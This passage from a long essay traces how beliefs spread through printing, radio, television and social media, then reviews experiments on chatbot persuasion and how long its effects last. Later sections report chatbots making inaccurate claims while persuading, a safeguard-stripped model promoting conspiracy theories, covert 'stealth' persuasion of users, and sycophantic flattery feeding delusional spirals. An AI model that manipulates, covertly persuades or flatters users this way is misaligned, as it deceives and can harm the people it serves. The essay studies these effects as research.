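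| Contact with Luther | Protestant by 1530, towns with it | Protestant by 1530, towns without it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 46% | 17% |
| Visits | 50% | 16% |
| Students at Wittenberg | 38% | 7% |

Konstanz and Überlingen, eight miles apart on opposite shores of Lake Constance, show how personal contact could spread the Reformation. Both were small, self-governing cities without a printing press. Konstanz sent five students to Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the city council. The city adopted the Reformation in 1527. Überlingen sent no students, burned Luther's books and stayed Catholic.

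Towns that sent their sons to study with Luther may already have been sympathetic to him, so the raw percentages may overstate the effect of his contacts. *Spreading Like Wildfire* (2020), by the same researchers, concludes that his network does not explain the Reformation's success on its own, but that the network and the trade routes between towns together explain much of it. Luther's opponents could use the same methods. *Competing social influence in contested diffusion* (Becker, Pfaff and colleagues, 2023) found that the network of Erasmus, the humanist scholar who opposed Luther's break with Rome, was associated with towns that did not convert.

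### How long the Reformation took

Seven years after the first town adopted the Protestant reforms, between a tenth and a third of German cities had done so, depending on which cities researchers count. If 1% had adopted them in 1523, the growth rate r was between 0.34 and 0.55 a year. That is faster than the change on a typical Pacific island but slower than the growth of the Nazi vote.

But this figure counts towns, and a town could convert by a vote of its council. In Strasbourg and Ulm the council took charge and brought in preachers who favoured reform. Some councillors wanted the Church's property, and others gave in to preachers and crowds. Princes had little to do with the change before 1530 but a great deal afterwards. *Adopting a New Religion* (Cantoni 2010) argues that introducing the Reformation was risky for a territorial lord, but less so if powerful neighbours had already adopted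 it. Such lords behaved much like Granovetter's rioters, who join in once enough others have. The Peace of Augsburg let each ruler choose the religion of his territory in 1555, 38 years after the Ninety-five Theses, and by then most of the German territories that became Protestant had already done so.

The printing press helped change the official religion of many towns within a decade, but schools, inspectors and neighbours took two generations or more to make Catholic and Protestant families choose different names for their children. Caesmann (2025), in *Getting Religion*, studied 4.9 million baptisms in 2,210 German towns and found that the two groups' choices stayed almost identical until the 1570s and diverged sharply from 1580. The gap had stabilised by 1618, a century after Luther's protest. Names diverged most in towns exposed to a new Jesuit college or Protestant academy, and where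 church inspectors visited more often. Parents also copied the names used in nearby towns of their own faith. Names indicate which group a family belonged to, but they are a weaker guide to belief, since a firm Protestant could still have named his son after a Catholic saint.

### Radio in Weimar and Nazi Germany

Radio allows a stricter test, because control of it passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis within weeks, while the transmitters stayed where they were. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with and without radio reception. From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with radio. Once Hitler became chancellor, he used radio heavily for his own campaign, and it raised the Nazi vote in the next election.

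The fastest growth in the party's vote, between 1928 and 1932, therefore happened while the most modern mass medium was working against it. Its jump from 33.1% to 43.9% in March 1933 came with radio on its side, but radio can have supplied only part of that. About a quarter of German households had a licensed set. Even if the broadcasts had persuaded 20% of the listeners who were not already Nazi voters, about the highest rate in the table, they would have added

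0.25 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.331) = 3.3 points

to the party's share, out of a gain of 10.8. People also listened at neighbours' homes and to loudspeakers in public squares, so the real limit may be higher. The arrests of Communists and the violence in the streets could explain much of the rest.

Hitler's in-person speeches seem to have mattered even less. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert compared places where he spoke between 1927 and 1933 with similar places where he did not. His appearances made almost no difference to the Nazi vote, except in the 1932 presidential run-off, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign.

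Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members and encouraged people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. The effect depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts increased attacks and denunciations most in places with a long history of antisemitism, and reduced them where antisemitism had historically been weak. Broadcasts that have opposite effects in different places can make a country more divided without changing its average opinion much.

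American research on radio and newspapers in the 1940s and 1950s found that after months of a presidential campaign, most voters held their original views more firmly than before. For decades, political scientists thought the media had minimal effects.

### Television and Fox News

Television first affected American politics by lowering turnout in congressional elections by about two percentage points a decade. Viewers spent less time on the newspapers and radio that covered local politics.

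Fox News, a conservative channel, began broadcasting in October 1996, and by 2000 about a fifth of American towns could get it on cable. Which towns got it early depended largely on quirks of the cable companies. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared more than 9,000 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel was available. They estimate that it persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers, depending on how many people were watching, and the table gives a figure of 11.6%.

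If Fox News moved a town from 56.0% to 56.4% Republican in four years, it added about 0.004 a year to r, about a twentieth of the rate at which Americans came to accept same-sex marriage. The effect seems to have grown with the audience. In 2017 Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated how watching the channel changed votes by using its position in the cable line-up, since people watch low-numbered channels more. Their model implies that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about half a point in 2000 and by more than six points in 2008. The 2008 figure relies on assumptions about how viewers' opinions build up over years, which can't be checked directly against the cable data. If it is right, Fox News added roughly 0.02 a year to r over its first 12 years. That is easily enough to decide elections, but at that rate a belief would take at least two centuries to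 spread from 10% to 90% of a population.

These effects may last only as long as people keep watching. In September 2020 Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week. After a month their views on several current issues had shifted. Most then went back to Fox, and two months later the shifts had largely disappeared.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

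Before the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run the largest experiments yet on social media and political opinion. In one, tens of thousands of consenting users saw posts in chronological order for three months, instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not detectably change. In another, researchers showed about 23,000 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. Polarisation, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims all stayed the same.

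A third experiment recruited about 35,000 users of Facebook or Instagram and paid about a quarter of them, chosen at random, to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote, with the rest as a control group. Those who left took less part in politics, with most of the drop online, but their views of the candidates and their hostility to the other party barely changed. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, though the estimate did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Removing political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect.

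The experiments have limits that could have hidden a larger effect. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it and may hear the same arguments. Six weeks is also too short to undo opinions formed over ten years of use, and voters' minds are hardest to change during a presidential election. Meta had taken temporary measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual. The results are strong evidence that feeds did not shift opinion within one campaign, but much weaker evidence about how social media affected the country between 2005 and 2020.

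In a Facebook experiment during the 2010 congressional elections, about 60 million users saw a reminder to vote with the faces of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. Their turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher than that of users who saw no reminder. The same reminder without the faces made no difference.

### Whether new media changed the speed

The evidence from Germany supports the view that a new medium can give persuaders an advantage. Rubin estimates that a city's chance of becoming Protestant depended a good deal on whether a printer had arrived decades before. Radio helped whoever controlled it. In both cases one side used the medium much more effectively, at least at first. Luther's supporters dominated German printing in the early 1520s, and the Nazis had a monopoly on radio from 1933. Where opposing views are easy to find, as in the United States, the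 effects are mostly a few points or less.

Audiences also learn to discount a source they know. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that newspaper endorsements of a presidential candidate moved voters only when the paper backed a party it usually opposed. *The Denver Post*'s surprising endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 had a persuasion rate of 6.5%, while *The New York Times*'s predictable one had a rate of 2.0%. Openly partisan newspapers in the late nineteenth century had no significant effect on their readers' votes. If this pattern is general, a medium may be most persuasive while it is new.

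Turchin doubts that new media change how religions spread, based on Stark's fieldwork and the anthropologist Scott Atran's research on young people who become radicals. Much of the evidence from other media fits his view. Canvassers did far better than postcards with the same words, and calls from volunteers did better than calls from marketing firms. Luther's students converted towns that his pamphlets had presumably also reached. But Turchin was talking about religion, which takes more commitment than voting, so he could be right even if television can shift an election by a point.

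Americans' approval of marriage between black and white people grew at about the same rate before and after the web appeared. Gallup measured it at 4% in 1958, 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021, a logistic growth rate of 0.094 a year in both periods. If the internet had sped up changes in opinion generally, as Burtell and Woodside believe, slow moral changes like this one should have accelerated once most people were online. This is only one survey question, and television spread during the first period, so the comparison can't show what effect television had. The share of Americans with no religion did grow faster for a while as smartphones spread, but the rise stalled while people spent more and more time online.

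All of these media sent everyone the same message or, at most, sent different messages to different people. None could answer a person's objections, as canvassers can and chatbots now can.

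## How far AI moves one person's beliefs, and for how long

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's stated opinions more than champion debaters or professional canvassers do, although most of the change disappears within a year. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides the best evidence, from four experiments in Britain with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers later added a follow-up survey from September.

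### Against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a partner who tried to move them towards one side, and rated the statement again. The partner was either a person or one of six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

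Compared with the control group, the AI moved people about 13 points. Every group of humans did worse.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
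| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They gained about one point, which could be due to chance. The highest estimate for any human in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average.

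Averages like these can hide very different reactions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from a chatbot, instead of only at the start and the end. About half of them barely moved. The rest moved a long way in the first few messages, then drifted part of the way back before the conversation ended. This analysis included only 84 people, but Hackenburg and colleagues' data also suggest that some people change sides. Among those who initially opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. This share is closer to what the logistic rate r measures than a change in an average is, but it was measured only minutes after the conversation.

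The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023, and the AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they had to type, and they are probably more used to talking. The sums were also small. The firm's real donors had given the charity an average of about £36 each, and it takes much less persuasion to get people to give away part of a pound they have just received.

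Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion has therefore probably come true for text chats with strangers, if the standard is the best human persuaders, but AI is still far from able to talk almost anybody into almost anything.

### Persuasion by volume

The AI's advantage over coached debaters came from how much it could write. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead vanished. People who talked to this slower AI also said that its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much as those other two ratings.

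The researchers think the number of factual claims explains the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and still did as well as the restricted AI.

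A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had already found that facts were important. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and what the models knew about the person.

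A model told to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two methods that work for human campaigners did worse than that simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

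Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its initial mass of text, affected persuasion more than the model's size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, while training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models and made a small one about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A group can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the largest model or permission from the company that owns it.

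Giving a model a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it or their demographic details added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, much less than many people feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and their samples were large enough to settle the question of interactivity for this kind of test.

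The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Fact-checkers and an AI with web access rated 81% of the claims overall as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every advantage they studied would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

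Lying does not seem to make such a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that a chatbot that needs very many facts will "eventually run out of good ones". In the 2026 experiments, people were bad at noticing false claims. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether they thought the partner had made things up.

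Persuasive ability has grown slowly compared with other AI abilities. The best unmodified model in the *Science* experiments, from March 2025, moved people 11.8 points. The models in the later experiments, which included several from 2026, averaged about 13 points. The two projects used different issues and instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of explosive growth.

### Candidates and conspiracy theories

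In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin, Rand and their colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's support for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 US citizens each talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). They knew it would try to persuade them. A conversation of about six minutes moved people who opposed the chatbot's candidate roughly two to four points toward that candidate on a 0–100 scale, and hardly moved those who already supported that candidate.

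The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The chatbots moved opponents about 10 points in these countries, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand suggests the effect was smaller in the US because Americans already knew both candidates well and had heard a great deal about the campaign, whereas Canadian campaigns are short. The largest effect was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that it reached double figures.

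According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, the effect fell by more than half when the chatbot could not use facts. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

These results suggest that AI persuades people most easily on questions they have thought little about. Few voters had a long-standing opinion on psychedelics, but most Americans had been hearing about Trump for years. Even when a chatbot persuaded people, it seldom changed how they planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, who did not take part in the study, told Science News that people felt warmer towards the other candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

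AI can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories, even though believers are famously hard to argue with. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with specific evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average. A believer who has collected many unusual facts can usually overwhelm a friend who argues back, but not a model that has detailed information about almost every theory.

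AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. These effects are too close to say that either was larger. However, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

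People liked the misleading chatbot better, rating its arguments as stronger and its manner as more cooperative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, promoted the theories as readily as the altered version and almost as successfully.

Instructing the model to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the model about as good at arguing against the theories. A newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. After a second conversation, in which the AI admitted the deception and corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came right after the first conversation, from the same source, and people outside an experiment are unlikely to get one. Participants also started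 out undecided, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100, and moving someone from 55 to 69 is probably much easier than moving them from 5 to 19.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier (median ten). In the conversations they re-rated, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. About 14% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans' effect remained, though the humans' remaining effect could be zero. The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

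About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any measurable effect on this second decision.

| What the AI argued about | Immediate effect | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| British policies, models from 2024 to 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after a median of ten months |
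| British policies, GPT-4o only | about 9 points | 36–42% after one month |
| Donald Trump or Kamala Harris | 2 to 4 points | about a third after one month |
| Giving to Save the Children | 21 pence of £1 | nothing detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Conspiracy theories people believed (2024) | belief fell by a fifth | the whole effect after two months |

The results for British policies suggest that opinion changes fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The ten-month follow-up found 1.9 points, although the true figure could be between 0.4 and 3.3. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, so they don't properly measure how the effect fades over time. Still, it looks as though most people returned to settled views, like those Kiley and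 Vaisey found in American adults, and a few kept part of the change.

The 2024 conspiracy experiment is an exception, since its effect did not fade in two months. One possible reason is that it changed what people thought had happened, while the policy experiments changed how they weighed considerations they already knew about. Someone who learns why a building collapsed may have no reason to go back to the old explanation, but someone who hears dozens of claims for a tax will soon hear arguments against it. Nobody has yet followed the conspiracy participants for as long as ten months, so their old beliefs may return too.

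People can talk to chatbots every day, so whether the effects of repeated conversations add up may matter more than the effect of one. If each monthly conversation moved someone 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next, the total would approach 12.9 / (1 − 0.4), or about 21.5 points, right after each conversation and fall to about nine before the next. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, which seems unlikely once a person has heard all the arguments.

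The only long experiment of this kind, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found that repeated covert persuasion by a chatbot had very little effect. The researchers built a chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

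The open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points if the five-point scale is converted to 0–100, which is almost the same as in the British experiments. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one point. The open conversation shifted 21 in every 100 people on whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, and the hidden persuasion shifted one in every 100.

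Part of the reason was that 40% of the people in the hidden persuasion group never heard the chatbot mention basic income. But those who did hear its arguments moved only about two points, and weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. The effect was larger among people who had a relevant conversation in the day before the final survey than among those who had one in the week before, as one would expect if each conversation's effect soon wore off. People in the group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

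This is good evidence against the idea that a company could quietly change its users' opinions with occasional remarks. It is weaker evidence about long, frequent arguments with a trusted chatbot, because the remarks were short and few. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The effect was about five times that of the remarks on basic income, and 60% of it remained three weeks later.

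### What the experiments do not measure

Nearly all of these experiments measure the stated opinions of volunteers paid to discuss a topic they had not chosen. Most of the topics were policies that have little to do with people's identities. Participants could change their answer without losing a friend, explaining themselves to their family or doing anything differently the next day. Effects that last for months are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, so some of the change must have been real. But it was more like the Finns' change of mind about NATO, which left their values intact, than a conversion.

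None of the experiments tried to convert anyone to a religion or recruit them to a movement. The nearest evidence concerns how people feel about the other political party, because party is part of many Americans' identity. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had about 1,100 Democrats talk to a chatbot for five minutes about either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. The conversation about Republicans made them feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect was gone a week later, and what remained was mainly among the strongest partisans. Five minutes is a short time to change attitudes that people have built up over years, but changes in policy opinions lasted longer after conversations that were not much longer.

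Religious movements grew through relationships, according to Stark, and a single 14-minute conversation with a stranger cannot provide one. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a chatbot might achieve as a companion. They also leave out people who would never agree to take part, and they don't test how an AI would do against a skilled human face to face or by voice.

### Long relationships and delusional beliefs

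Some people who talk to chatbots for months come to believe extraordinary things. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the most detailed record, examines about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 such people. That is roughly 20,000 messages per person, while the typical conversation in the British experiments had six exchanges. Nine people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. Four felt that they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. GPT-4o wrote the replies in 81% of the conversations.

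The usual explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. The user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot finds support for it, the user grows more confident, and the chatbot agrees with the stronger version. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly, and even if the chatbot only chooses which true facts to mention. Suppose five true facts should each double the odds that an idea is true, and five others should each halve them. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all ten should stay there. If the chatbot mentions only the five favourable facts, and the person takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise to 32 to 1, which is 97% confidence.

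In these cases the chatbot strengthens a belief the user supplies, whereas in the experiments it argued for a position. Kokotajlo expected people to use persuasion tools to strengthen their existing beliefs, and these cases are an extreme and unintended version of that.

These cases also appear to be rare. The same paper reports that the Human Line Project, a group that collects them, had documented almost 300, and that people had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Many others must go unreported. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on it. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to about 560,000 people and 1.2 million people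 respectively, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI called the figures rough and said that the groups overlapped.

These numbers do not show how many people a chatbot made ill, because roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who were already unwell. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence, because it looked in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI was distorting someone's view of reality. It found a severe risk of this in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300) and signs that the distortion had actually happened in 0.048% (about one in 2,100). These are percentages of conversations, not people, and someone deep in a delusion may account for hundreds of conversations.

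*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue 677 stretches of conversation from the logs of 18 people who had been through a delusional spiral. The chatbots still showed behaviours associated with such spirals.

Most of these people came to believe different things, so their cases are unlike the spread of a religion or an ideology. When one person works out a theory of faster-than-light travel with a chatbot, nobody else believes it, and half a million people with separate theories would not form a movement. The belief that AI is sentient is the most likely exception, because about half of the 19 people discussed it and any user of any chatbot can come to it alone.

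## From one conversation to a whole population

AI can change what a population believes only if it moves many people in the same direction and the change lasts. The shift in the average is roughly

shift = reach × immediate effect × retention − what opposing persuaders undo

Suppose a campaign gets a tenth of British adults to have one conversation with an AI about a policy, and the AI does as well as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues. It moves those people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points are left ten months later. The national average has then moved by

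0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19

or about 0.2 points, before anyone argues the other side. The uncertainty in the ten-month figure puts the result anywhere between 0.04 and 0.33 points. Even if every adult in the country had the conversation, the average would move by only 1.9 points.

Right after the conversations, the average would be 1.3 points higher, nearly seven times the long-run shift. A party that needs votes on a particular day could hold its conversations in the week before and lose little of the effect to forgetting, but a religion or an ideology has to keep its converts.

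### Talking to an AI every month

People who use chatbots can have the same kind of conversation many times. The simplest assumption is that the effects add up and that each fades by the same proportion every month. To fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, an effect has to keep (1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10), or 82.6%, of its size each month. With one conversation a month, the total then approaches

12.9 / (1 − 0.826) = 74 points

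Most opinions don't have that much room to move, since someone who starts at 50 can rise by only 50 points. The total is still too large if the effect fades faster at first. If 40% of the effect is left after one month, as in the GPT-4o experiments, and the rest fades steadily to 1.9 points by the tenth month, the total is about 62 points, because most of it comes from the part that fades slowly.

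The assumption that every conversation works as well as the first must be wrong. The table shows the results under other assumptions for people who start at 40 out of 100 and talk to the AI once a month for a year. The last column gives the shift in the national average if a tenth of the population does this.

| How well later conversations work | Shift after the twelfth conversation | Shift in the national average |
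|---|---|---|
| As well as the first | 67 points (only 60 are available) | 6.7 points |
| Each closes the same share of the remaining distance | 36 points | 3.6 points |
| Each only restores the original effect | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| Each adds half as much as the one before | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| Only the first has any effect | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |

The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, so a forecast of mass persuasion by chatbot depends mainly on how much each conversation after the first changes people's beliefs. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to different numbers of openly persuasive conversations.

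The closest evidence comes from Velez and colleagues, whose chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income for eight weeks. They used each person's earlier chats to estimate how often the subject could come up naturally. The third of participants with the most opportunities later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. This fits the lower rows of the table. However, the comparison is between about two brief remarks and about one. The chatbot typically spent only 54 words on basic income in each of these conversations, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

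*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right design. In it, 770 Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person kept to one subject, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and rated after each conversation how much it had changed their views. But the study had no group that talked only once, and self-reported changes of mind are less reliable than ratings taken before and after. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so those who found the exercise tedious or irritating had mostly left.

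The lower rows of the table seem more plausible for a single policy, because someone who has heard 37 factual claims about it in January will hear many of the same ones in February. A companion that talks to someone about everything can approach a belief from a new direction each time, but none of these experiments tested that.

### What it costs to get people to listen

Campaigns also have to get people into the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Laboratory studies measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

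Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans. In the first, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower university fees that states charge their own residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. In the second, a newer chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

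They then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent about $200 on Facebook and Instagram ads and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the AI. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change, the cost is $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered that to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, lowered it to $48.

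For comparison, they estimated that online video advertising costs about $100 per persuaded voter. An unskippable ad costs about 5 cents per showing, and they assumed that it lastingly persuades one viewer in 2,000, which is 1% of the effect they had measured in the survey. They chose 1%, the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident when they judge how persuasive a message is. The experts' median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7 per persuaded voter.

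Chen and colleagues didn't apply any such discount to the chatbot, and they acknowledge that this could make it look better than it is. If the same discount applies to both, the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as the advertisement, whatever the discount is. People who type replies to a chatbot are probably more attentive than people waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot deserves a smaller discount. But if the experts' median is right, the chatbot would cost more even if its effect weren't discounted. The claim that AI persuades voters for less money than ordinary campaigning therefore depends on one pessimistic assumption about advertising. A model twice as persuasive would only halve the chatbot's cost.

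Chen and colleagues put more weight on scale than on cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw their paid advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them, and that recruiting everyone on Prolific in the United States would persuade about 5,500 more. They concluded that chatbots did not at the time pose a substantially greater threat to democracy than existing campaign methods, but that this could change as models improved and it became easier to get people to talk to them.

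### How many people use chatbots, and for what

A company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't need to recruit anybody. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February. About half used chatbots, about a quarter used them every day, and 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. But about 70% of nonusers said they were unlikely to start within a year, and roughly three quarters of people aged 65 and over, who vote at high rates, never used chatbots.

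Few of these conversations are about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of Americans' conversations, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about a fifth compared with states that voted later.

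Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for the last week of September, during the midterm campaign. Elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, accounted for 5.75%. At those rates, someone who has one conversation a day would discuss an election about twice a year and some political subject every two or three weeks, usually a different one each time. A monthly conversation about a single policy, as in the table above, would therefore be very unusual. At most about one American in ten uses Claude, so its users may differ from other people, but the midterms came up in only 0.7% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' own platform.

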